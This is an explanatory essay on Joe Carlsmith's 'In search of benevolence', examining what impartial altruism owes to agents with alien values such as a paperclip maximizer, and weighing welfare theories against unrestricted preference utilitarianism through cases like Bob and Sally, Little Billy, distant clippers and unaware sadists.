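# What would it mean to be good to a paperclip maximizer? Joe Carlsmith's "In search of benevolence"

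## What is the dilemma about helping others?

*In search of benevolence* is a moral philosophy essay that Joe Carlsmith published on his blog, Hands and Cities, on 19 July 2021. It concerns impartial altruism, which means promoting the good of others for its own sake and counting everyone equally. People who try to live this way, even in one part of their lives, need some idea of what is good for others. Carlsmith asks where that idea could come from if no fact independent of anyone's attitudes determines what is good for them. In his subtitle, he poses the problem for a paperclip maximizer: "what should you get Clippy for Christmas?"

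Clippy is an imagined agent whose only final goal (the only thing it wants for its own sake) is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a machine far more intelligent than any human whose sole goal is to manufacture paperclips. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the idea first, on a futurist mailing list. LessWrong posters took the nickname from the animated paperclip in older versions of Microsoft Office, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki.

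Choosing a present is usually easy because what people want overlaps with what is good for them. A friend who wants a warm coat will usually be better off with one. Clippy has wants, but nothing that most people would call a good life. It cares about friendship and comfort only so far as they lead to more paperclips. Paperclips were deliberately chosen as an example of something not worth wanting. In the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), Yudkowsky explains that they stand for "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Even somebody ready to find value in very strange places would see none in a paperclip. So the giver has to choose between a present that seems worth having but that Clippy doesn't want, and one that Clippy wants but that seems worthless.

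One box of paperclips is cheap, and most people would probably buy it for the maximizer. The question is harder when the gift is expensive or the money could go to others instead. It also comes up with people, who often want something other than what their well-wishers think is best for them.

### What people want and what is good for them

Carlsmith begins with two pictures of the beings an altruist might help. He calls them ontologies, a philosopher's word for accounts of what exists. The preference ontology consists of agents, each with a ranking of possible worlds, or complete ways things could go, by how much they want them. These rankings reflect idealized preferences, meaning what the agent would want overall if fully informed and after reflection. Someone who reaches for a glass of water without knowing it contains poison does not, in this sense, prefer to drink it. Carlsmith thinks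 idealization has serious complications, which he discussed in his previous post and sets aside here.

The welfare ontology consists of individuals and how good a possible world is for each of them. Philosophers generally connect "good for" with prudence, or rational self-interest. Welfare and preferences can both be represented by assigning each individual a number, so it is easy to treat "Bob prefers this world" and "this world is better for Bob" as the same claim.

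In Carlsmith's counterexample, a man named Bob wants his sister not to suffer, even if he will never hear about it. Suppose also that Bob has a slightly nicer holiday in the world where she suffers, and that she cares only about her own life. The numbers are invented, and only the two worlds in the same row are meant to be compared.

| | World 1: the sister is well | World 2: the sister suffers, and Bob never hears of it and has a nicer holiday |
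|---|---|---|
| How much Bob wants this world | 9 | 2 |
| How good this world is for Bob | 6 | 7 |
| How much the sister wants this world | 8 | 1 |
| How good this world is for the sister | 8 | 1 |

Bob prefers World 1, although World 2 is slightly better for him. His sister's pain is bad from his point of view, and he would give up a lot to stop it. But he neither feels it nor knows about it, so it is not bad for him as welfare is usually understood. The sister's two rows match because she is selfish, and only an entirely selfish agent is sure to prefer what is better for itself.

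The pictures also involve different kinds of claim. What Bob would want after reflection is ordinarily an empirical question, even if it is hard to answer, while what is good for Bob is a normative question about what he should want insofar as he is looking after himself.

Philosophers in the utilitarian tradition usually explain altruism with the welfare ontology, which gives each person a number for their welfare. An egoist cares only about their own number, while an impartial altruist cares equally about everyone's. One formal test of impartiality is indifference to swaps: if Bob is at 10 and Sally at 20, swapping their numbers makes no difference to the altruist. Carlsmith describes this kind of altruism as universalized selfishness, since the altruist takes up everybody's self-interest.

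All of this assumes that individuals are the right things to assign welfare numbers to, and some of Carlsmith's utilitarian friends doubt it. They suspect that only something finer-grained really exists, perhaps single experiences. If we can redraw the boundaries between lives at will, we can describe the same world as one long, happy life or as a vast number of tiny, poor ones. A theory about how welfare should be spread across lives then has no fixed distribution to evaluate. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that individuals are the right unit.

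### Why subjectivism leaves the welfare slots empty

Normative realism is the view that some things are good or required regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist can hold that facts about welfare are also independent of attitudes, and that we assign welfare numbers by discovering those facts. In a later essay on why people who reject realism should bother with ethics, Carlsmith compares the realist to a map-maker with a territory to chart. Without the territory, the true map would be whatever map people would draw after thinking for a very long time about what to draw, and he doubts that this is map-making in any normal sense. His best guess is that ethics is an especially general form of deciding what to do.

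The 2021 essay deals mainly with subjectivism, the view that what an agent has reason to do depends on that agent's own idealized attitudes. On this view, if you would still prefer joy and friendship after full reflection, you have reason to promote them, and Clippy likewise has reason to promote paperclips. People can be badly wrong about what they would want if they knew more, but a subjectivist can't say that Clippy, having reflected perfectly, is missing something it ought to see.

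Carlsmith also assumes that idealized values do not all converge, so you and Clippy would still value different things however long you both reflected. If everyone's values did converge, an altruist could act on the shared values, and whether realism is true would matter much less in practice.

The assumption is easiest to accept for an agent like Clippy. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilization a fortune for every paperclip. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food and do science along the way. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent, with no defect in its ability to reflect. Bostrom gives a reason why such a goal would last. A rational agent that wants one thing above all will not make itself want something else,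 because it would then probably get less of the first thing.

Humans are a less clear case, because Bostrom doubts that people always have a single top goal, and Yudkowsky thinks a person's values can shift as the person gets smarter. Some convergence among humans is therefore still possible, but Carlsmith's question arises as long as there could be one agent that doesn't converge. Such an agent would not be evidence against realism. Yudkowsky says that an agent could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips. A realist can agree, because this is a claim about what motivates an agent.

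A subjectivist may want to be an impartial altruist in the standard way, by attending to welfare. They already have the preference ontology, because the world contains agents who want things. To show that the welfare ontology is missing, Carlsmith has the reader look at the world as Clippy would. Clippy sees agents with various values, including Joe, who seems to like certain creatures to be in certain complicated arrangements and mental states. Clippy needs to know what Joe will pay for, trade for or fight for, because these could affect the supply of paperclips. It doesn't need to know which of Joe's preferences concern Joe's own good, and nothing it can observe distinguishes them from the rest. As for what Joe *should* want, Clippy thinks the answer is paperclips. Clippy would not get far by applying the idea of self-interest to itself either, because it makes paperclips neither for itself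 nor for others.

Subjectivists have to decide what counts as a person's interest based on their own idealized attitudes. This is hard to grasp because self-interest is so familiar, and health and pleasure seem obviously to be part of it. A subjectivist can describe how much pleasure a life contains or how many of the person's wishes come true, but treating any of these as the proper object of prudence is a further, normative step. An altruist can't avoid that step by deferring to Bob's opinions about his own interest, because those opinions are more of Bob's attitudes, alongside his wish that his sister be well. The altruist still has to decide to give them special standing.

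Perhaps a subjectivist should do as Clippy does and drop the idea of "good for" altogether. Carlsmith takes this suggestion seriously, but he resists it because altruism seems to be about helping and responding to other people, and versions that lose this start to sound like Clippy. Some kinds of utilitarianism can seem to aim at filling the universe with pleasure, much as Clippy would fill it with paperclips, and people can seem to matter only as the places where the pleasure happens. He thinks this impression is unfair to the most attractive forms of hedonistic utilitarianism, whose defenders recognize that somebody is experiencing the pleasure. He still wants to keep the idea of "good for", so the subjectivist has to construct a welfare ontology.

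### Two groups of theories, and the dilemma

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families:

- Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends on certain experiences, chiefly pleasure and the absence of pain.
- On preference-based theories, it depends on whether people get what they want, or some part of what they want.
- On objective list theories, it depends on having certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and accomplishment.

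Carlsmith quotes his girlfriend's reaction ("wow, what an unappealing bunch of options") and wonders whether the division is exhaustive. An objective list can be any length, so hedonism is in effect a very short one. Some candidates combine the families, such as pleasure taken in something genuinely good.

Carlsmith instead divides theories of welfare into two groups. The first contains only the view that welfare is overall idealized preference satisfaction, which means that a world is good for you to the extent that you would want it, everything considered, if you were informed and had reflected. The second contains every other theory, including hedonism, objective list theories, and any preference-based theory that counts only some preferences, such as those about your own life.

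Bob's case shows why one preference-based theory of welfare is grouped with hedonism and the other is not. If welfare is overall idealized preference satisfaction, Bob's two rows in the table become one, and World 1 is better for him because he wants it more. If only his preferences about his own life count, his wish about his sister is excluded but the holiday still counts, so World 2 is better for him, as it would be under hedonism. Bob would still choose World 1. An altruist who leaves out some of what Bob wants can rank the worlds differently from Bob, and for a subjectivist, leaving it out was the altruist's own decision.

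Theories of welfare disagree more sharply about what to give Clippy. If welfare is overall idealized preference satisfaction, the right gift is whatever leads to the most paperclips, even if Clippy never owns them or knows they exist. If only preferences about one's own life count, there may be nothing to give, since Clippy has no final preferences about its own life. A hedonist would try to give Clippy pleasure, if it can feel any, and an objective list theorist might try friendship.

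An altruist who equates welfare with overall idealized preference satisfaction, and who treats everyone impartially, arrives at unrestricted preference utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the combined satisfaction of everyone's idealized preferences, whatever those preferences are about. This view requires a way to add up different agents' preferences, but no judgment about which preferences are worth satisfying.

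Altruists face a dilemma over which theory of welfare to use. If they equate welfare with overall idealized preference satisfaction, they have to serve every preference there is, including preferences for paperclips and for the suffering of others. If they use any other theory, they will sometimes give people what the altruists value instead of what those people want more. That looks like imposing their will on those people, and if subjectivism is true, no higher authority settles whose will is right.

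Carlsmith likes neither option, but he thinks it is less bad to impose one's will to some extent, with conditions. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he still rejected pure preference utilitarianism but argued that others' preferences deserve some weight of their own.

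## Why not give others what is good for them?

Carlsmith raises the same objection to every theory of welfare that leaves out some of what people want. If altruists follow such a theory, the people they help will predictably wish the altruists had done something else. He thinks this can happen even when the wishes are fully informed, survive reflection and harm nobody, and some of them are admirable. This makes the result harder to accept than if the wishes were foolish or ill-informed.

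### The recipient would have chosen differently

Carlsmith's first example is himself. Suppose you want to do something for him, and you can either send him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the utopia. If you send the ticket anyway, for his sake, he will be "extremely pissed", although he would still rather have the cruise than nothing. Yet on many theories of welfare the cruise is better for him, because a utopia he never sees can't add to his pleasure, and his wish for it isn't really about his own life.

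A utopia would be good for an enormous number of other people, so an impartial altruist would probably choose it whatever Joe wanted. The objection arises only when we ask what to do for Joe in particular. Carlsmith also admits that ordinary presents are different, because it is hard to guess someone's charitable aspirations well enough that they would prefer the result to something conventionally nice.

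His second example affects only the two people in it. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. You can give them five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. As a hedonist, you choose the even split because it produces ten units in total rather than nine. Sally and Bob are both angry when they find out, because they wanted Sally to have the nine and would still want this after any amount of reflection.

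Carlsmith doesn't put a number on "mostly". As an illustration that is not in his essay, suppose Bob gives a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to Sally's pleasure and 1 − *w* to his own, and prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. The even split scores 5*w* + 5(1 − *w*), which is 5 whatever *w* is. Nine units for Sally score 9*w*, so Bob prefers the second option when *w* > 5/9, or about 0.56. The last column of the table uses a weight of 0.8.

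| | Sally's pleasure | Bob's pleasure | Total pleasure | Bob's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Nine units for Sally | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7.2 |

So Bob can care more about Sally than about himself and still take the even split, as he would at a weight of 0.52. The more devoted he is, the more total pleasure the pair would give up. If he cared only about Sally's pleasure, both of them would prefer six units for her to five units each, even though this would reduce their total from ten units to six.

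A hedonist might reply that Bob enjoys seeing Sally happy, or that their anger is unpleasant. But the numbers are supposed to include whatever Bob enjoys, and the anger matters to a hedonist only if they find out. If you could keep your choice secret, you would be back to the even split.

A better reason for ignoring what Bob wants for Sally is that counting wishes about other people would count Sally's pleasure twice, once through her own wishes and again through Bob's, which puts people nobody loves at a disadvantage. This is a serious worry when the help could have gone to such a person, but here Bob and Sally are the only people affected. They agree with each other, and the altruist overrules them both. Carlsmith finds it suspicious that only the altruist ends up preferring the outcome.

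### Does it help to have the facts on your side?

This looks like paternalism, which usually means interfering with people's liberty, against their will, for their own good. Sending someone a cruise ticket doesn't interfere with their liberty, but like paternalism, it puts the helper's judgment of the person's good ahead of the person's own wishes.

People who defend paternalism often have in mind someone who will later be grateful for it. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is against discouraging a way of life merely because it seems bad or offensive, but allows going against people's short-term preferences for their long-term benefit. It suggests, for example, raising alcohol taxes so that fewer people become alcoholics. A drinker might well come to agree with that, but Bob and Sally won't change their minds, because Carlsmith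 has stipulated that their preference survives reflection.

A normative realist can still defend the even split. Suppose pleasure is in fact what is good for Bob and Sally, and the altruist knows it. The second assumption is a large one, and critics of paternalism often attack it. Even if both hold, it may be wrong to do what is objectively best for people who want something else, and the realist may have to argue about that for a long time. But the realist can at least deny that the altruist is acting on a mere personal preference. The altruist is imposing what Carlsmith calls "God's will", meaning what the normative facts require.

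Subjectivists can't appeal to an objective fact about what is good for people. If they have chosen to treat pleasure as what is good for people, they give pleasure even to people who want something else more. Carlsmith compares them to Johnny Appleseed, an American famous for planting apple trees in many places. In the comparison, he turns up at your farm with apple trees whatever you hoped to grow. He brings them because they are "his thing", not because they make farms objectively better.

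The comparison is a little unfair to how such altruists see themselves. They think of welfare as what is really worth having, rather than as what they want other people to have. But if someone asks why a harmless wish of Bob's counts for so little, the subjectivist ultimately appeals to their own values.

Carlsmith's earlier essay on alienation and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true) suggests that how much better off the realist is depends on the kind of realism. On what he calls externalist realism, the thing you should do could hold no appeal for you at all, however deeply you understood the world. The highest good might turn out to be helium, for example. People could study the proof of this, find no mistake in it, and still be unable to care about making more helium.

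Now suppose an altruist knows that helium is also what is good for Sally, and fills her house with it. Sally could understand everything about helium and still never see why anyone would want it. The altruist can say that this isn't a matter of personal taste, but that won't make it feel any less like an imposition to Sally.

Carlsmith's own example of this kind of alienation is more extreme. You die and find yourself in a cage in Hell, where demon guards tell you that God wills your confinement, possibly forever, and that you must not resist. If externalist realism is true, it could be right for you to submit even though you could never understand why, however wise you became. He finds this possibility much harder to live with than a punishment he would accept if he understood it.

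According to internalist realism, anyone who fully understood the good would be drawn to it. If the even split were what everyone had most reason to want, Bob and Sally would come to want it too, and overruling them now would be more like raising the alcohol tax. Permanent disagreement would be either impossible or a sign that the altruist had the facts wrong. Carlsmith says this is the form of realism that appeals to him intuitively, but he finds it very hard to make sense of, because it's unclear how learning a fact could change someone's motives regardless of what they cared about before.

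The third view in that essay is close to the subjectivism of the later one. Bob would still want the nine units to go to Sally. If the third view is true, he isn't missing anything, and the altruist can't even tell him that he is making a mistake.

I think this supports Carlsmith's claim that subjectivists have more trouble with the objection, but the difference is smaller than the phrase "God's will" suggests. The difference is largest if internalist realism is true, which is the version of realism he can't explain. A subjectivist who defers to Bob is still acting on their own values, just like one who gives Bob pleasure.

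### Giving only what people are glad to get

So far the altruist may seem to be handing out things at random, and Carlsmith points out that this isn't so. Almost every theory of welfare involves some liking or wanting on the part of the recipient:

- Pleasure and pain plausibly consist partly of wanting a feeling to continue or to stop, so it's hard to imagine someone who is completely indifferent to both.
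- Theories that count only some preferences involve the recipient's wants by definition.
- Many of the usual goods on an objective list, including friendship and the appreciation of beauty, require caring about something. Knowledge and accomplishment don't, but it is doubtful that knowledge makes life go better for someone who has no interest in it.

An altruist who uses one of these theories will therefore tend to give people, especially human beings, things they like. But they may want something else far more, or may not want the gift at the moment. Carlsmith likes pleasure, for example, but a great deal of it right now might distract him from projects he considers more important.

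The altruist could give people only what they prefer to getting nothing. This would rule out the worst case in the essay, which involves the experience machine. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, this machine gives you any experiences you like while your body lies in a tank. Carlsmith has met people who accept that, side effects aside, they are morally obliged to push him into one and trap him there, even though he adamantly refuses. Some of them add that they don't want to do it, which they attribute to something like weakness of will. He stresses that they are very nice people and that he doesn't expect them to try, but his reaction to this sort of altruism is still "stay the hell away".

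The condition forbids pushing Carlsmith into the machine, since he would much rather be left alone. But one could also forbid it by saying that people have a right not to be trapped, regardless of what would be good for them. A hedonist who accepted this right could leave Carlsmith alone without giving up hedonism as a theory of welfare. So the machine example counts more against the view that we should always maximize welfare than against any particular account of what welfare is.

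But neither a right against interference nor the condition that he prefer the gift to nothing would help Little Billy. He wants an Xbox much more than a wildflower guide, but his grandmother wants him to have the guide. He would rather have the guide than no present, so she meets the condition, and she violates no right of his by choosing what to buy. She has still picked from his wish list according to her own ranking. If subjectivism is true, neither of them is objectively right about what is best for Billy. Carlsmith describes what is left as a clash of wills over Billy's life, and his grandmother is winning it because she has the money.

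Billy is a child, which may distract some readers. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, said that his principle of liberty applied only to adults, and a grandmother might reasonably expect a boy to thank her in twenty years. To support Carlsmith's objection, the case has to assume that Billy would still prefer the Xbox if he were fully informed and had thought it over. Then Granny can't claim to be serving his wiser self. Some readers will still side with her, and I doubt that they are all confused. A present can be a way of sharing something the giver loves, which is a good reason to give a wildflower guide, though that reason is partly about Granny.

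### What the golden rule adds

Carlsmith objects that giving others what is good for them fails a kind of golden rule test when the recipient wishes you had acted differently. He refers readers to *The golden rule* (2014), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on his blog, *Rational Altruist*. Christiano wrote that the maxim about doing unto others captures most of his moral intuitions. Because almost everyone finds the rule appealing, he wanted to know how he had ended up with unusual views, such as giving priority to future generations and thinking it important to bring new people into existence.

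Christiano's explanation is that the rule also covers people who don't exist yet, and he treats their preference for coming into existence as he would want others to treat his own. He acknowledges that the preferences of merely possible people cause problems for this view. Elsewhere he has written that the rule appeals to him for reasons beyond having favors returned in repeated dealings. He wants to relieve the suffering of people who have little to offer him, largely because he would want the same from them if their situations were reversed. That matters for Billy, who can't return his grandmother's favor.

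A few months before the benevolence essay, Carlsmith (2021) used the golden rule in a similar way in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*. He imagines that a man named Wilbur looks through Joe's whole life, then gives up a pleasant walk to spend a few tedious hours operating a machine that creates Joe. Joe would be deeply grateful. Then Joe gets the machine and can create Michael, who would love being alive. Since Joe would want others to give him the chance to live, he thinks he should give it to Michael. In *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, the same essay under another title, Carlsmith says he is looking at Michael as a human being, and at what Michael cares about, rather than seeing him as a container for extra goodness.

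Joe and Michael both love life, so that example doesn't test what to do when values differ. When they do differ, the wording of the rule becomes a problem. George Bernard Shaw advised against doing unto others as you would have them do unto you, because their tastes may not be the same. If Granny would like a wildflower guide for Christmas, she may be following the rule exactly when she gives one. So might a hedonist who pushes someone into the experience machine, if he would sincerely want the same done to him. The philosopher Alan Tapper argues in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?* that the rule has no special value in explaining when benevolence is right, and these cases lend his view some support.

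Carlsmith needs a different reading, in which you imagine being the other person and having their wants instead of your own. If Granny imagined being Billy in this way, she would hope for the Xbox. This reading fits most people's wish to be helped on their own terms. It also applies to more than children and friends. An altruist who imagined being Clippy, with Clippy's wants, would hope for paperclips.

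## Why not give others what they want?

An altruist who wants to pass the golden rule test with Billy, Bob and Clippy could give them all what they want. Carlsmith finds this policy, unrestricted preference utilitarianism, appealing. He imagines turning the altruistic part of himself into an "everyone slot", equally a friend to every agent, and wonders whether one could make grass out of paperclips to please two parties at once. The policy would also let a subjectivist move beyond the values they happened to start with. It appeals to him less as he thinks about it more, though some familiar objections have little to do with that.

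### Charity, tennis balls and loops

Critics often complain that an unrestricted theory of welfare counts too many preferences. Greaves and Lederman cite the preferences that lead someone to donate to charity, which don't seem to add to the donor's own well-being. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which you meet a sick stranger and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he later recovers without your knowing. If welfare is overall preference satisfaction, his recovery made your life go better.

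Carlsmith agrees that selfish and altruistic wants intuitively differ, and that it would be nice to keep the distinction. But he doesn't much mind losing it, because altruists who insist on promoting Bob's self-interest clash with Bob when he cares more about Sally than about himself. This seems right as far as the altruist's decision goes. If "welfare" is the wrong word for what the stranger's recovery gives you, the altruist can drop the word and still ask whether to help the stranger for your sake.

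Other wants seem worthless. One man wants the number of tennis balls in a faraway box to be even, though he will never find out whether it is. Another wants to count the blades of grass in his backyard over and over, and gets no pleasure from it. He resembles John Rawls's example of a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. As Heathwood points out, it is hard to see why full information would have to rid people of such wants.

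Carlsmith imagines the tennis-ball man hoping, praying and weeping, and he would happily add a ball to the box. It helps that he would give up little by doing so, and he leaves open whether he would give up as much for this as for helping someone flourish in a more conventional way. Still, he sympathizes with the man, and he suspects that some things he himself likes would look silly to aliens.

Preferences about preferences raise a more technical problem. The philosopher Ben Bradley has explored cases in which someone wants their own life to go badly. Suppose you have a desire of strength 5 for an apple and one of strength 10 that your life go badly, and your welfare is the total strength of your satisfied desires minus that of your frustrated ones. You don't get the apple, which lowers your welfare by 5. If your life is going badly, the second desire is satisfied and adds 10, so your welfare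 is 5 and your life is going well. If your life isn't going badly, the second desire is frustrated, so your welfare is −15 and your life is going badly. Getting the apple wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the two results would then be 15 and −5.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, replies that satisfaction can come in degrees. Let *d* be the degree to which your desire for a bad life is satisfied, from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied). Without the apple, your welfare *W* is −5 + 10*d*. Suppose also that welfare at any moment lies between −*M* and *M*. In Skow's simplest version, *d* falls in a straight line from 1 when your life is as bad as possible to −1 when it is as good as possible, so *d* = −*W*/*M*. Substituting this gives:

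*W* = −5 − 10*W*/*M*, and therefore *W* = −5*M*/(*M* + 10)

For example, if *M* is 40, *W* is −4 and *d* is 0.1. Your life is going somewhat badly, your desire that it go badly is slightly satisfied, and there is no contradiction. The straight line and the limit *M* only make the sums easier. As long as *d* changes continuously with *W*, some value of *W* will make the two sides equal. This does rule out a desire to be badly off that switches from fully satisfied to not satisfied at all at exactly zero, but Skow sees little reason to think that anyone has such a desire.

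Allowing for degrees doesn't resolve every loop. Carlsmith mentions a city of saints who each rank worlds by whatever ranking comes from combining everyone's. If the combined ranking put paperclips first, every saint would too, and combining their rankings would put paperclips first again. The same is true of joy, or anything else, so nothing determines what the saints want. Skow doesn't settle a similar case, in which someone's only desire is to be well off, but he notes that a consequentialist would need a definite answer to rank the worlds this person lives in.

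In Carlsmith's experience, such loops arise almost as soon as one tries to say what a preference utilitarian should do, because the utilitarian's own preferences have to be counted too. He doesn't think this is a problem for the theory in particular. People can also have paradoxical beliefs, such as a belief that the belief itself is false, and that hardly shows that true beliefs can't be good for anyone.

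### Whose preferences count?

Carlsmith can feel much the same about Clippy as he does about the tennis-ball man if he imagines Clippy lying awake in its robot bed, hoping for more paperclips and picturing them shining in the sun. He would gladly make this Clippy some clips that it would never know about. But his sympathy quickly drops when he takes the human features away and imagines a Clippy with no consciousness or emotions. This Clippy is a mobile factory running sophisticated software, and it looks like a swarm of paperclips spreading over everything it owns. It respects property rights, so nobody needs to defend themselves against it.

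If satisfying preferences is what matters, helping only the first Clippy is hard to justify, because it seems to favor whoever happens to trigger sympathy. Helping both requires caring about an unconscious factory for its own sake, which doesn't excite Carlsmith either. The problem gets worse if talk of preferences is mainly a compact way to predict what a system will do. Viruses, corporations and religions might then have preferences, and perhaps thermostats and forest fires would too. You can refuse to bargain with a forest fire because it will never return the favor, but altruists are supposed to help those who can't repay them.

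A preference utilitarian could define preferences more carefully. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, distinguish two kinds of theory. On the first, you want something if the thought of it would make you happy or yearn for it. On the second, you want it if you would try to get it. They think it is fair to choose whichever concept makes preference-based ethics most plausible. One might choose the first, for instance, and say there is no moral reason to bring about something if the thought of it arouses no longing or pleasure.

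Heathwood draws a similar distinction between finding something truly appealing and merely being disposed to pursue it. He applies it to another of Parfit's cases, which gives a reason to draw the distinction even apart from paperclip maximizers. In this case, someone injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always get one. You should welcome the injection if all satisfied desires improve your life, but perhaps not if only desires for what truly appeals to you count.

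This probably excludes thermostats. But it also means that preferences count only if whoever has them can feel, so the factory's don't count, however single-mindedly it pursues paperclips. Carlsmith allows that the connection may be less arbitrary than it looks. He suggests that consciousness might involve having a perspective that others can imagine looking out from, and that the felt goodness or badness of experience might be what motivates every preference.

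In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith is more open to giving agents without sentience some moral standing. He asks whether we should tolerate and respect cooperative, law-abiding AI systems that may feel nothing, and he leans towards yes. He doubts that our current concepts of sentience and consciousness will hold up well enough for so much to depend on them morally. Refusing concern to an agent because it isn't conscious might one day look like refusing it because the agent contains no phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. He also imagines aliens who examine human introspection, find that it has the wrong functional set-up, and declare that we aren't "schmonscious". We wouldn't want them to deny us moral concern for that reason.

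The views in the two essays are closer than they seem. The later essay is about how to treat agents with whom we share a world, especially whether we may torture them or deny them basic rights. When the question is what to build with one's own resources, Carlsmith is still happy to aim at whatever matters about consciousness. But he needs another way to explain why you can own a laptop but not a slave. He tentatively appeals to agency, cognitive sophistication, and whether something would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. These criteria would presumably exclude forest fires, but a preference utilitarian who adopted them would be admitting that having preferences isn't enough.

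### Agents who don't exist yet

When Carlsmith considers whether to create someone, he asks how good life would be for that person, even though the person may never exist. A simple way to include possible people is to assign each of them a welfare number in every world, with zero wherever they don't exist. This is easy for a hedonist, because people who don't exist feel no pleasure. But an agent's preference can be satisfied even in a world where the agent doesn't exist.

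Suppose you are deciding whether to create Clippy, which wants there to be paperclips and doesn't care who makes them. To use invented numbers, say that Clippy would make 800 in its lifetime, and that you could make 1,000 yourself from the resources needed to build it. The best thing you can do for Clippy is then to make the paperclips and not create it, even though creating it might seem kind. If you created it anyway, it would be angry when it found out that you could have made more paperclips.

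Clippy is one of infinitely many possible agents with preferences about worlds they don't exist in. Every possible ranking of worlds is held by some such agent, and infinitely many of these agents don't mind not existing as long as they get what they want. For each agent that prefers one world to another by some amount, another has the opposite preference by the same amount. If these pairs cancel out, every world gets the same score and the altruist has no reason to do anything. It isn't clear that they do, because an infinite collection of positive and negative numbers may have no definite total. Carlsmith thinks the result might be total neutrality or "some kind of Eldritch craziness", and he finds neither attractive.

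We could instead count an agent's preferences only in worlds where the agent exists. Creating Clippy would then benefit Clippy, even though Clippy would have wanted you to make paperclips rather than create it. Mass-producing agents that are easy to please would also be a simple way to do good. Carlsmith imagines zillions of tiny unconscious agents that all want a single bit to be on, or two plus two to equal four, though he admits this isn't the most charitable picture. Parfit's drug does something similar within one life, by creating a desire and then satisfying it.

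Whether creating satisfied preferences does any good depends on what is valuable. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Österberg holds that the satisfaction of a preference is valuable, while Rabinowicz holds that the thing preferred is. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find neither view plausible in the end, but they grant that Rabinowicz's fits how wanting something seems from the inside. It also fits Clippy, which cares about paperclips and not about having satisfied preferences. On Rabinowicz's view, adding an agent that wants two plus two to equal four does no good unless someone already wants such agents to exist.

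Rabinowicz also holds that preferences in the actual world determine what is valuable in every other world. If we want the rain forests to survive even in a world where nobody cares about them, their survival would be good there, though it would satisfy nobody in that world. Van Roojen (1996) points out that the two views then give different advice about situations in which people would have different preferences. Österberg would satisfy those preferences, while Rabinowicz would bring about what we actually prefer. Rabinowicz's view is a strange one for an altruist who hoped to stop imposing on others, and van Roojen doubts that, so understood, it is a form of utilitarianism at all.

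Another way to stop the mass production is to deny that a satisfied preference is better than no preference. Christoph Fehige defends this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). A frustrated preference of strength *s* counts as −*s*, while a satisfied or absent one counts as zero. Giving people Parfit's drug or creating the tiny agents therefore adds no value. But no world can score above zero, so a utopia in which one person gets an unwanted papercut is slightly worse than an empty world. This comparison is about which world it would be better to have in the first place. It doesn't imply that killing the people in an existing utopia would be good, since that would frustrate their wish to go on living.

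### Distant clippers and unaware sadists

Carlsmith's main reason for rejecting unrestricted preference utilitarianism would still apply if everyone agreed on whose preferences to count. He imagines that he could save human lives, prevent animals from suffering and help to build a flourishing future, but then learns that distant star systems contain so many paperclip maximizers that he would satisfy more preferences overall by building paperclip factories. The maximizers will never interact with anyone on Earth or find out what he did. He would rather not build the factories, and he expects some readers to find this obvious.

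Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces AI systems, each with preferences set by a different, randomly chosen ranking of possible worlds. A preference utilitarian living in a part of the universe that these systems will never see would have to keep rearranging that part to suit them, in effect spending a lifetime randomizing it.

Sadists make the problem worse. Suppose *N* sadists, scattered across the universe, each want with strength *s* for someone to suffer in a certain patch of desert, though they will never learn what happens there. The victim wants not to suffer, with strength *v*. If we add up preferences, the suffering should go ahead once *Ns* > *v*. If *v* is 1,000 and *s* is 1, it takes 1,001 sadists. If *s* is 1,001, it takes only one. A hedonist can ignore these sadists because they get no pleasure from the suffering, but has trouble with sadists who watch and enjoy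 it.

Now suppose that 1,001 clippers want a patch of desert turned into paperclips, each with strength 1, and a conservationist wants it to stay sand with strength 1,000. The calculation is the same as for the suffering victim. Most people would mind losing the sand much less, but a preference utilitarian can't explain why, because they count the victim only as someone whose strong preference is outweighed. Carlsmith finds that suffering is different for him, and concludes that he isn't a preference utilitarian.

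Fehige and Wessels mention a standard defense of utilitarianism, that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about science-fiction cases. Nobody will ever have to settle the desert case, but someone can still learn from it that they care about more than the total. For a subjectivist, what that person would care about on reflection decides the matter.

One repair is to count a preference only if the person who has it becomes aware that it is satisfied. Heathwood discusses such a requirement as an answer to the case of the stranger who recovers. It would exclude the preferences of the unaware sadists and the distant clippers, but also those of the tennis-ball man and Carlsmith's wish for a utopia he will never see, so the altruist would again send Carlsmith a cruise ticket. The sadists' preferences would also count again as soon as someone told them about the desert.

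The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. His principle of preference autonomy held that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences" (quoted by Heathwood). But in the same 1977 article, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, he excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige you to help him hurt another out of malice.

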